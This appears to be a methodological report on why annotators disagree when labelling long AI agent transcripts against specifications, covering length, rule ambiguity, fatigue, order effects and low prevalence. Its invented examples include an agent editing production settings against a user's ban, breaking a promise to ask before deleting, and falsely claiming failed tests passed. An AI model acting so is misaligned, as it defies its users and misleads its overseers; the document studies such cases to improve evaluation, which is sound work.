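Comparing agreement on short runs with agreement on long ones would not show whether length itself lowers agreement, because the two sets usually involve different kinds of work. In *LongRCA Bench*, software repairs average 287 steps and the service tasks in VitaBench average 55. If annotators agreed less on the repairs, the reason might be only that code is harder to read.

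The number of roles that annotators can blame for a failure also changes. The shorter VitaBench runs have two roles, and one of them is responsible for 82% of the failures. Annotators who guessed in those proportions would agree 71% of the time. TravelPlanner runs average 166 steps and have up to seven roles, with the blame spread more evenly, so the same kind of guessing would produce agreement only 18% of the time. Chance alone could therefore make raw agreement on roles much higher on the shorter runs.

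A tolerance measured in steps causes a similar problem, because the same tolerance is looser in a short run than in a long one. The median run in Who&When, the older set of failed runs, has 10 steps, so two labels in it are seldom more than five steps apart. In a run of 156 steps, a window of five steps on either side covers about 7% of the record. Different systems also divide the same activity into different numbers of steps. The accommodation agent in the travel example produced its five notes in a single output, which the record counts as five steps but another system might have recorded as one.

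Harder tasks tend to produce longer runs, and an agent that struggles leaves more mistakes for annotators to choose between. Projects also employ different people, from students to professional translators, and give them different instructions. A long run also gets less attention per step unless annotators spend proportionally more time reading it. This last difference is partly a consequence of length, but a team with enough money could remove it by paying for more reading time.

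Comparing long and short runs from the same source, using the labels that Zhang and colleagues collected, could remove some of these differences, but the sample is small. If TravelPlanner's share of the 310 pairs matches its share of the collection, it has about 186 pairs. Dividing them into three groups by length would leave 62 in each. The difference in agreement between the shortest and longest groups would then have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a large effect of length.

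### How mistakes accumulate over many steps

There is also an argument from arithmetic that length alone can lower agreement, even if annotators read every step equally well. Suppose that an annotator wrongly flags a harmless step with probability f, independently at each step, and writes "violated" for the episode if they flagged anything. On a clean run of n steps, the probability of a wrong verdict is

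1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 0.5%, the chance of at least one mistake is 9.5% in a run of 20 steps and 63% in a run of 200. The chance rises because the longer run gives an equally careful annotator ten times as many opportunities to make one.

Missed violations also cause disagreement. Suppose that a transcript contains one violation and that two annotators each notice it independently with probability 0.7. Both notice it in 49% of cases and both miss it in 9%. In the remaining 42%, only one notices it, so they disagree. A longer transcript changes these figures only if it makes the violation harder to notice, which seems likely when readers skim.

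The next table combines the two kinds of mistake. It assumes that half of the runs are clean and half contain one violation, and keeps the same two error rates throughout. The last two columns cover both kinds of run.

| Steps in the run | Clean runs wrongly flagged by one annotator | Disagreement on clean runs | Agreement on all runs | Kappa on all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 17% | 72% | 0.41 |
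| 60 | 26% | 38% | 63% | 0.27 |
| 200 | 63% | 46% | 67% | 0.09 |

Kappa falls almost to zero at 200 steps because the verdict then depends much less on whether the run contains a violation. An annotator flags 63% of clean runs and 89% of runs with a violation, compared with 9.5% and 73% at 20 steps. Percent agreement barely changes and is higher at 200 steps than at 60. On clean runs, disagreement peaks at about 140 steps, where each annotator wrongly flags half of them. Agreement on clean runs then rises because both annotators wrongly flag more of them. At 600 steps, they would both wrongly flag about 90% of clean runs and disagree on only 9%.

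Missed violations can be just as misleading. If each annotator's chance of noticing the violation fell from 0.7 to 0.3, they would still disagree in 42% of cases, but both would miss it in 49% and both would notice it in only 9%. A team that monitored only the disagreement rate would see no change, although each annotator was now missing 70% of violations.

Long runs may also contain more violations, which makes the episode verdict easier. If there are three violations and each annotator independently notices each one with probability 0.7, both will write "violated" in about 95% of cases. In about 8% of cases, both will write "violated" without having noticed any of the same violations. This is another reason to have annotators cite the steps their verdict depends on.

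The assumed false-alarm rate strongly affects all these results, and 0.5% may well be too high for a careful reader. An annotator who rechecks each flag before giving a verdict will withdraw many of the false ones. At a rate of 0.05%, a clean run of 200 steps has the same 9.5% chance of a wrong verdict as a clean run of 20 steps at 0.5%.

Independence is the weaker assumption, and it fails in several ways:

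- **Mistakes cluster within a run.** An annotator who misreads a request to be careful with a folder as a ban on touching it will flag every later edit there. That is one mistake, although it produces many flags. If false alarms come in clusters, a wrong episode verdict is less likely than the formula implies for the same average rate per step.

- **Two annotators find the same things difficult.** Suppose that half of all violations are obvious, so that everybody notices them, and that each annotator notices the other half with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.7, but disagreement falls from 42% to 24%, while the share of violations that both annotators miss doubles from 9% to 18%.

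- **One finding affects the next.** After noticing a violation, an annotator may read the rest of the run more suspiciously, or may stop looking because the episode verdict is already decided. Fatigue can also change the error rates between the beginning and the end of a run.

The first two usually raise actual agreement above what the simple model predicts, though the second doesn't make the labels more accurate. The table is therefore more useful as a warning about what can happen than as a prediction of a particular team's results.

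*LongRCA Bench* required its annotators to name exactly one step, so they could not accumulate false alarms and none of this applies to it directly. A longer run instead gave them more plausible steps to choose from.

### An experiment that would isolate length

The cleanest test would have annotators look for the same violation in short and long versions of one episode. A team could start with a 20-step run in which at step 3 the user bans a change and at step 15 the agent makes it. The team could then lengthen the run to 60 and 200 steps by inserting ordinary work, such as opening files and running tests. The request, the ban, the banned change and the final result would be the same in every version.

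Inserting the padding between the ban and the edit means that the reader has to remember the ban for longer, while inserting it after the edit only adds material to read. A study should include both, because researchers who padded in only one position could mistake a difficulty with memory for a difficulty with the amount of text.

Each version also needs a control without the violation, in which the user permits the change before the agent makes it. Without these controls, an annotator who flagged everything would get a perfect score. Several experts must check the inserted steps against the whole list of clauses to make sure they contain no violations, which would probably be the most tedious part of the preparation. Each annotator should see only one version of an episode, since anyone who had already found the edit would know where to look.

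Hu and colleagues built something similar for testing agents. They took real failures, repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that only one root error remained, and cut each run at points from 0 to 25 steps after the error. Human annotators checked the results. Researchers could give the same records to readers and measure how often they find the error, although 25 extra steps is a modest range. The later cuts are also a biased sample, because Hu and colleagues kept a cut only if the error had not yet become evident, which left 602 cases at the earliest point and 231 at the latest. A fair comparison would have to use only the failures available at every point.

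The experiment would take about 200 hours of reading, less than a third of the 650 hours for the 500-transcript project described earlier. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 65%, it would need about 135 pairs of readings at each of two lengths. The estimate assumes that each reading takes 10 minutes for a short run and 35 for a long one, and it excludes the work of building and checking the episodes.

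Adding another group of annotators who have two hours for each long run would be worth the further 540 hours. If agreement and accuracy recovered, the remedy for long transcripts would be a larger budget. Otherwise, more time for the same kind of reading would be unlikely to solve the problem, and a team would have to change what it asks annotators to look for or how it presents the transcripts.

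## Disagreement about the rule and disagreement about the record

Two annotators may disagree because one of them overlooked something in the transcript, or because they saw the same passages but interpret a clause of the specification differently. More reading time can help in the first case but is unlikely to help in the second. A reader cannot tell from the labels alone which of these happened.

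Both can occur in the invented coding run, where the user bans changes to the production configuration at step 3 and the agent makes one at step 140. Suppose that the user also writes at step 90, "Do whatever you need to get these tests passing." Three annotators read the run:

- Ana skims the opening and misses step 3. She sees a routine edit at step 140 and writes "not violated".
- Ben finds the ban but thinks that the message at step 90 lifted it. He also writes "not violated".
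- Chloe finds both messages and thinks that general encouragement does not lift a specific ban. She writes "violated".

Ana and Chloe disagree about the record, and Ana would at least have to reconsider if someone showed her step 3. Ben and Chloe disagree about the rule. They differ over whether step 90 contradicts the ban at all, so the principle that a later instruction overrides an earlier one does not settle their dispute. Ana and Ben agree only by accident, which shows that annotators' labels can match even when one of them has missed a passage.

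An annotator who misreads a passage is wrong about the record, just like one who misses it. Mistaking the production settings for a test copy is an error of this kind, whatever the annotator thinks of the clause. It is harder to tell whether a disagreement is about the rule or the record when the user's own words are vague. In practice, a dispute can be treated as one about the rule if an extra sentence in the guidelines would settle it, as it would for Ben and Chloe.

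### Short responses, where there is little to miss

Studies of short responses show roughly how much people disagree when they can easily read everything. Huang and colleagues had pairs of annotators judge 90 single chatbot replies, each against one requirement of their code for social behaviour. The pairs agreed on 88.9% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.76. In a second study of 180 replies, 20 for each of nine requirements, they agreed on 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.73. Across both studies, trained readers disagreed on about one reply in eight.

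The second study also compared the human annotators with three automated judges, which had the same rubric. The table gives percent agreement for five of the nine requirements.

| The reply must not contain | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | GPT-5.4 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up personal information | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Hooks to prolong the chat | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
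| Unsolicited flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Deference to doubtful claims | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Deliberately human-sounding speech | 75% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% |

With only 20 replies per requirement, 75% and 95% differ by four replies, which could easily be chance. The differences between the judges are better established, because Huang and colleagues ran all three on about 90,000 replies. GPT-5.4 found a hook in 79.3% of the replies checked for one, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. Both had the same short text and instructions, so a missed passage is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers had revised their rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and they suggest that other judges may read the same wording differently. Human annotators could too, so a team that revises its guidelines with one group of annotators should test them on people who weren't involved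 in the revisions.

The flattery results suggest that agreement between models is not reliable evidence that a rule is clear. On the large set, the three model judges agreed well with one another about flattery, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82, and the human annotators reached 0.76 with each other. But kappas between the judges and the annotators were only 0.33 to 0.44. The models seem to share an interpretation of the requirement that differs from the annotators'.

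Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, report higher human agreement on a simpler question. They asked models for help with research misconduct, such as inventing the last values in a table of results, and varied how openly each request revealed the misconduct. Three annotators labelled 997 replies as complying or refusing. All three gave the same label to 88.3% of the replies, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.878.

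That kappa somewhat overstates the agreement. Together with the percent agreement, it implies chance agreement of only about 36%, but with two labels Fleiss' measure of chance agreement cannot fall below 50%. This is probably because the harmless control requests had their own pair of labels, which nobody could confuse with the others. On the misconduct requests alone, kappa would be about 0.81.

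Agreement also varied with the wording of the request:

| Version of the request | All three annotators agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 0.618 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 0.898 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 0.657 |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 0.898 |

The examples suggest that agreement depends on what the user asks for. In the two versions with high agreement, the user asks for a product, such as a finished row of the table, and an annotator can easily see whether the model supplied it. In the other two, the user often asks for advice or whether a plan is acceptable, so the annotator must decide whether the answer helps with the misconduct or excuses it. Disguise doesn't explain the difference, since agreement was as high on the most disguised requests as on any others. Annotators will probably also agree more often on clauses about something visible than on clauses about the character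 of advice.

The short-response figures that come closest to a developer's own specification are also the least useful, because they don't show how often two people would agree if they started from the clause and the response alone. Wang and colleagues had two doctoral students check compliance with rules drawn from OpenAI's Model Spec, and they agreed 98.4% of the time, but the students were only saying whether they accepted scores that an automated judge had already given. The researchers also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for a separate check of pairs of responses, one meant to comply and one meant to violate. One of the three raters in that check was GPT-5.2, and the question identified which response was meant to comply.

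### Categories that readers cannot apply consistently

Annotators can agree very poorly even on fairly short material. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether research questions in astronomy had attracted later work. For each of 90 questions, annotators read abstracts of later papers and judged whether that work had answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or ignored it. The two human annotators, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, had access to written decision procedures and worked examples, but their kappa was 0.17.

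Mao blames the categories, particularly because they don't specify how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question substantially resolved. That is plausible, but one annotator was a non-expert, so some of the disagreement may come from misunderstood abstracts, which would make it disagreement about the record rather than the rule. An annotator could also overlook a sentence more easily in a set of abstracts than in a single chatbot reply.

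Another of Mao's experiments isolates the rule better, though the annotator was a model. When GPT-4.1 judged the same items twice with the same instructions, its labels agreed at a kappa above 0.9. Mao then replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word. Agreement with the original labels fell to 0.57, so the model had relied partly on what the names suggested. Human annotators may do the same with the title of a clause, especially if they remember the title better than the text.

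In this study, too, models agreed with each other more than with people. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with the professional team.

### Clauses that conflict or leave room

Specifications contain clauses that are hard to apply even when the facts are clear. Under one set of rules that Wang and colleagues drew from the Model Spec, the model should use a warm, gentle tone and keep refusals to about a sentence. Suppose a distressed user asks for something the model must refuse, and the model declines in one short sentence. One annotator may cite the rule on brevity and pass the reply, while another cites the rule on warmth and marks a violation. Wang and colleagues ranked their rules, but annotators without such a ranking have to improvise one, and two annotators may choose different orders.

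The rubric for the misconduct study contradicts itself. It defines a refusal as a reply that gives no useful guidance for misconduct, but it includes a grade for refusals that still give actionable help. A reply that refuses and then explains how to commit the misconduct fits both "compliance" and the lowest grade of refusal, so a careful annotator could defend either label. This probably had little effect, since Meguimtsop and colleagues report that fewer than 0.3% of refusals received that grade.

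*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for difficult clauses on a much larger scale. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and compared the responses of twelve models. They found three kinds of weakness in current specifications, and each would cause a different dispute between annotators:

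- Some principles contradict each other, so two annotators can cite different clauses for opposite labels.
- Some are too coarse to separate a good response from a poor one. An annotator who dislikes a weak answer may call it a violation, while another notes that no clause forbids it.
- Some are open to more than one interpretation, as with Ben and Chloe.

The researchers also found that violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models' responses diverged most, and they propose using such divergence to find gaps in a specification. Some of this increase would be expected even if the text were clear. If a clause allows only one course of action and the models split between two, some of them must be breaking it. Divergence is therefore a good reason to look at a clause again, but it doesn't prove that the wording is at fault. It also differs from disagreement between annotators,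 who might find some of the same scenarios easy to label.

### Clauses that need the earlier record

Missed passages matter most for clauses that an annotator cannot apply to a single step. A ban like the one at step 3 is the simplest case.

An annotator who misses a permission will record a violation that did not occur. In the code that Huang and colleagues use, an informed adult can override a requirement, for example by asking for role-play. If a chatbot describes its childhood at turn 40, that is a violation unless the user asked it to play a character at turn 2 and has not since ended the game. An annotator who finds the permission but misses its withdrawal will overlook a real violation, which is also the error that missing a ban causes.

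Automated screening has the same problem. To find conversations that went wrong after a clean start, Huang and colleagues used filters that read each user message with its reply but not the earlier turns. They stopped at the first message that was not casual chat, which limits the risk, but a filter applied to one turn at a time cannot account for what the user permitted earlier.

An agent's own promises can matter too. Suppose an agent says at step 20 that it will ask before deleting anything, then deletes a folder of temporary files at step 150 without asking. The deletion might be harmless and within the agreed scope. The possible fault is the broken promise, which an annotator can see only if they remember step 20. Whether it violates a clause on honesty is a question about the rule, because the agent may have meant the promise when it made it.

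Some conduct is a fault only when repeated. Offering further help at the end of one reply is ordinary politeness, but the same offer after each of 60 replies may be a way to prolong the chat. Meguimtsop and colleagues note that research misconduct may also emerge gradually over several steps, which their benchmark does not test. Annotators applying a clause about repetition may disagree about the record because they count different numbers of instances. Even with the same count, they may disagree about the rule because they differ on how many instances are too many.

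### Telling the two apart

A team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by letting annotators see each other's evidence:

1. **Collect citations with every label.** Annotators cite the clause and their evidence even when they write "not violated", by listing the instructions and permissions they found and the step that came closest to a violation. Otherwise nobody can tell whether Ana considered the ban or never saw it.

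2. **Compare the citations.** If both annotators relied on the same passages, they probably disagree about the rule, although one of them may have misread something.

3. **Exchange the passages.** Each annotator receives all the steps that either of them cited, in their original order and with enough context to understand them. They do not see the other person's label or reasons, because a junior annotator might simply defer to a senior one.

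4. **Relabel independently.** Anyone who changes a label says which passage changed their mind.

5. **Count the results by clause.** Conflicts that disappear after the exchange point to missed evidence. Conflicts that remain point to the rule.

Some people will change their minds on a second look even without new evidence. GPT-4.1 changed 3% to 7% of its labels when Mao ran the same instructions again, and tired people may well change more. The team should therefore ask a random group of annotators to reconsider with only their own passages. The 500-transcript project described earlier had 200 conflicts, and its results might look like this:

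| | Saw each other's passages | Saw only their own |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 160 | 40 |
| Resolved after relabelling | 104 (65%) | 6 (15%) |
| Remaining | 56 (35%) | 34 (85%) |

In this invented case, about 15% of conflicts were slips that a second look would fix. Another 50% came from passages that one annotator had missed or undervalued, and the remaining 35% were probably disagreements about the rule. If each annotator needs five minutes per conflict, the exercise adds about 33 hours, or 5%, to the 650 hours the project already needs.

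The counts can mislead. Showing an annotator a ban next to the edit that broke it hints at the other annotator's label, so some will change their answer just to agree. A conflict can also persist because both annotators missed a relevant passage. Exchanging passages only for conflicting labels misses cases where both annotators made the same mistake or agreed for unrelated reasons, as Ana and Ben did, so the team should include some matching labels too. The exchange also cannot help if the transcript itself is incomplete or false.

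The same procedure would make agreement figures for long transcripts easier to interpret. For instance, the 40.3% agreement on the root step in *LongRCA Bench* may reflect disagreement about the rule, disagreement about the record, or both.

### Different remedies

When annotators miss evidence, the remedy is to help them find it with more time, a search function, or a list of the user's standing instructions and permissions compiled before labelling starts. A majority vote is a poor remedy, because one annotator with a verified citation should outweigh two who never saw the passage. If three annotators each have an independent 70% chance of noticing a violation, a majority will notice it 78% of the time, but at least one will notice it 97% of the time.

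More time and better search do not help when the rule is the problem. Somebody with authority over the specification has to decide what the clause means and write the decision down. For the coding run, the ruling might be that a general request to finish a task does not lift a specific ban unless the user mentions the banned action. Annotators can then check for a message that mentions the action instead of weighing how permissive the user sounded. After the astronomy result, Mao similarly recommends using fewer labels, writing conditions that a reader can check, and requiring a set level of human agreement before anyone scores a judge against the labels.

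A ruling can also shift the dispute to a different question. After the ruling above, annotators could still disagree about whether "you can touch the settings" refers to the production settings. The team has to measure agreement again on new transcripts, because annotators who have already discussed a case will agree on it even if the new wording is unclear.

### Lasting disagreement as noise or as information

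There is a reasonable case for treating the remaining disagreement as noise. A developer that wants to know how often its model breaks a clause needs one answer per transcript. The specification is the developer's own document, so the developer can say what it meant, and an annotator who reads it differently is mistaken. A conflict may also be due more to the annotator than to the clause. If one person is involved in most of the conflicts on a clause that everyone else applies consistently, it makes sense to retrain that person.

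The opposing view is that a lasting split is evidence about the specification. If several trained annotators have seen the same passages and still disagree, the text has probably not settled the case, and a model trained on it may not have a settled answer either. Replacing their labels with a single verdict removes the evidence that the clause needs work. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their code reflects normative choices that not everyone shares. Some disputes over flattery or deference may be of this kind, with annotators who understand the requirement but differ about how much praise is too much.

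The second view is more convincing when many different annotators still disagree after sharing their evidence. It is much weaker for disagreements on long transcripts before evidence is shared, since these may arise only because someone skimmed past step 3. A team can serve both purposes by publishing one final label for each transcript and keeping the original labels and citations beside it. If Ben and Chloe's dispute recurs in 30 other runs, the developer can report the violation rate under each reading and then choose the reading it wants.

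## Fatigue, drift and order effects

Annotators can disagree with themselves as well as with each other. An annotator who catches a violation on Monday morning may miss the same one on Friday evening, and one who applies a clause for a month may become stricter without noticing. These changes have several possible causes, though people tend to blame fatigue for all of them. Each cause would produce a different pattern in the labels.

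| | What changes | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness within one transcript | The reader pays less attention to the later steps | Annotators miss more violations near the end of a transcript and recover when the next one begins |
| Decline over a working session | Attention falls with the hours worked | Annotators miss more as the session goes on, wherever the violations are, and recover after a break |
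| Drift in standards | The annotator's reading of a clause moves over weeks | The same transcript gets a different label a month later, usually in the same direction, and rest doesn't reverse the change |
| Influence of the previous item | One case makes the next look milder or worse | Even in random order, a label depends partly on the item before it |

A simple count of flags by position in the transcript would not reveal reader fatigue. If agents break more rules late in a run, the count could stay level even as readers miss a growing share of the violations.

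### Stable and falling quality in long projects

The largest study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017), analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and found almost no decline. Workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Each task took three or four minutes, and the collection ran for three to nine months. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, and accuracy means agreement with a majority of other workers.

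| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

These changes are small, although the first row means that errors rose from 2.1% to 3.4%. But workers could stop whenever they liked, and the table leaves out anyone who tired of the work and quit before 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues also measured quality over each worker's whole time on a task, so someone who tired every evening and recovered by morning would look stable. The study is good evidence against long-term decline on short tasks, at least among people who choose to continue, but not about a single long session.

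A much smaller study found a steep fall in agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a short training round, they labelled seven batches of 500 tweets between March and May. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last on Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance using only the number of labels. If the calculation used all five labels, pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

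The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last of the three labels on a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

A gap of several days can affect labels only if the students' standards or attention changed between days. The table could reflect such drift, but the gaps also grew during the project, from less than a day on average in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Anything else that got worse over the spring could therefore have produced the same results. Comparing short and long gaps within one batch would help, but the four groups in the table pool all the batches.

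The 0.98 also looks suspiciously high. Three people working separately would be unlikely to reach the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they were probably working side by side or had agreed when to start. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked. There is no direct evidence that they did. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest instead that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly.

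The researchers treat the students' runs of identical labels as a sign of inattention. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. A change in the tweets could also lengthen the runs. In a random sequence, the average run is about 1 / (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. With the final mix of labels, even a perfectly attentive annotator would have an average run of about 1.6. If positive tweets made up 6% of a batch instead of 15%, that average would be 1.8.

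The pattern of confusion might distinguish drift from inattention, because drift on one boundary between labels should concentrate disagreements there, while inattention should spread them across labels. The paper's results section describes growing confusion between negative and neutral tweets, but its discussion section instead describes a broad rise in confusion across all pairs of labels.

Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, in the fifth batch, when the students had tests and assignments due. They were most likely busy and took less care, though drift would fit the figures about as well. The study did not measure whether agreement fell within a session, so it doesn't show that long sessions tire people.

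These results conflict less than they seem to. The Mechanical Turk workers mostly judged plain facts about images, and those who disliked the job could leave. The students had to separate negative from neutral, where the boundary is vague, and the project depended on all three of them. Labelling against a specification is more like the students' work, because it needs a few trained people to make borderline judgements for weeks.

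### Annotators who contradict themselves

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) tested how stable labels are by asking 16 crowd workers to label the same short texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The workers gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, and the most consistent worker did so in 81.5%.

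Workers agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time, which is probably lower than on ordinary material because the researchers had chosen 50 texts per task on which earlier annotators disagreed. Different workers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. If two people had exactly the same tendencies on every text and their wavering was random, they would agree with each other as often as each agreed with themselves. On that assumption, about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between workers would remain even if they all had the same tendencies. Retraining annotators to share one view of the rule could remove only the other seven or so.

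Annotators also seem to contradict themselves more when more time passes before they label the same item again. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this, one with intervals from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month.

However, a changed label may be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) had 25 people label social influence techniques in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again. The average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, but annotators rated the second round as more demanding. Their labels also changed a lot. Self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts.

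Markiewicz and colleagues think that the annotators, especially the experts, had learned something. The experts named more consequences in the second round, and language models given the later labels as examples did slightly better on the main set of texts. The models' improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the later labels may just follow the same conventions as the main set's labels. Annotators labelled the first 30 texts before a session that clarified the task, and the main set after it. The study had no reference labels, so it cannot show that the new answers were more accurate.

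### The influence of earlier items

Order effects are easier to establish, because researchers can vary or track the order. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found them in three crowdsourced datasets. The label given to an item could shift towards the previous item's label or away from it. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes a shift away in judgements of hate speech, where annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. Similarly, an unapproved edit to a settings file might look trivial to someone who has just read about an agent deleting a customer's database.

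Annotators' judgements also change with the number of items they have seen. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied this in hate-speech annotation in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, and Beck reports that people became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. This could come from tiredness, getting used to unpleasant language or learning the task.

The order of the questions can also affect annotators' answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when a question about offensive language preceded it. Rearranging a checklist of clauses could therefore change the measured violation rate.

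### Missing what is rare

Most steps in most transcripts break no rule, and visual-search experiments have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a replication, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people missed 42% of targets at 50% prevalence and 60% at 10%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. This effect on people's ability to find violations is separate from the arithmetic by which low prevalence reduces kappa.

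Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. The standardized difference was 1.8, which is very large. Their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. The true shift in how much evidence people demand may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

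The effect is stronger when people learn after every display whether they were right, because they soon discover how rare targets are. Without feedback the shift is smaller, and in some classification tasks it reverses, with people stretching the category to include milder cases as clear ones become rare. Annotators seldom learn after each transcript whether their label was correct, so they could become stricter or more lenient. The hate-speech annotators became more lenient, but one small effect on tweets is weak evidence about other clauses.

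Mind wandering may partly explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls and periodically asked them whether their minds had wandered. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. Low prevalence led to more misses, but in most analyses prevalence explained little once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. They still believe prevalence has some direct effect. If they are right about attention, fatigue and rarity are partly the same problem, because people's attention drifts during long stretches with nothing to find.

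None of these miss rates should be applied to transcripts. The experiments used letters, X-ray images and similar displays, which people search in seconds for a target they can recognize on sight. Finding a violation in a transcript takes memory and interpretation. Like medical images, though, transcripts stay in view, so an annotator can go back. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance research used brief signals that vanished, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on.

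The prevalence of violations also depends on whether they are counted per episode or per step. If half of the episodes in a project contain one violation in 200 steps, only 0.25% of steps are violations, and adding more violating episodes would raise that share only slightly. Model-generated flags could make violations more common among the steps an annotator checks, but they introduce their own biases.

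The tendency to expect nothing and stop searching early probably carries over, even if the numbers don't. It may be worst for the clauses that agents break least often. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looking for several targets at once did better on each target the more often it appeared. An annotator with ten clauses to check may likewise look hardest for violations of the two that agents usually break.

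### Tiredness within a single transcript

None of the studies above measures whether annotators' performance declines within a single agent transcript. The studies use tweets, images, short dialogues and search displays as items, and they compare performance across items instead of between the beginning and end of one item.

The closest evidence on how annotators read comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which used mouse tracking to record how people read a prompt and two candidate responses before choosing the better one. Annotators re-read a response in about half of the trials, usually the one they then chose, and rarely returned to the prompt. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, but longer reading paths and times were associated with lower agreement. Hard comparisons probably take longer and also cause more disagreement, so the second finding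 doesn't mean that slow reading lowers agreement.

If annotators of long transcripts also seldom return to the beginning, they could be fully alert at the end of a run and still miss a breach of an instruction they read near the start. Any test of fatigue therefore has to distinguish forgetting from inattention.

### Checks that a project can run

The 500-transcript project described earlier has 1,000 readings of 35 minutes each and takes 650 hours in total. The table shows roughly what each check would add.

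| Check | What it can detect | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Violations planted early and late | Falling detection within a transcript or a session | About 109 hours, plus the time to create them |
| Random order | Influence of the previous transcript | Almost none |
| 50 repeated transcripts | Inconsistency and drift | About 29 hours |
| Time stamps | Long sessions, implausible speed and gaps between annotators | Almost none |
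| Session limits | Decline over a session, if the limit varies at random | About 14 hours |

Planted violations are the only check here that measures misses directly. The team makes two versions of a clean transcript, adding the same violation at step 20 in one and step 180 in the other. Each annotator sees only one version. The violation should be recognizable from the steps around it, so that detection depends little on memory. For example, the AI could claim that the tests passed just after a log shows that they failed. If the team also randomly spreads these transcripts across the working day, it can compare detection rates early and late in a session.

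The check takes a long time because it needs many readings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of violations caught, a team needs about 93 readings at each position, which accounts for the 109 hours. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 415 hours. Someone also has to write the planted steps, adjust later steps that would contradict them, and check that the result looks natural. Annotators who recognize one plant may start to look for others.

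Planting test cases may be less useful for improving detection. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen every image.

Each annotator should get the transcripts in a different random order, which takes little effort to arrange. If a team labels all its coding runs in the morning and all its travel bookings in the afternoon, it cannot tell whether poor afternoon labels come from tired annotators or a difficult task. But shuffling takes away the benefit of staying with one kind of task, and Beck notes that it conflicts with active learning, in which a model picks the next item for people to label. The steps inside a transcript must stay in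 order, but the software can shuffle the clauses on the checklist.

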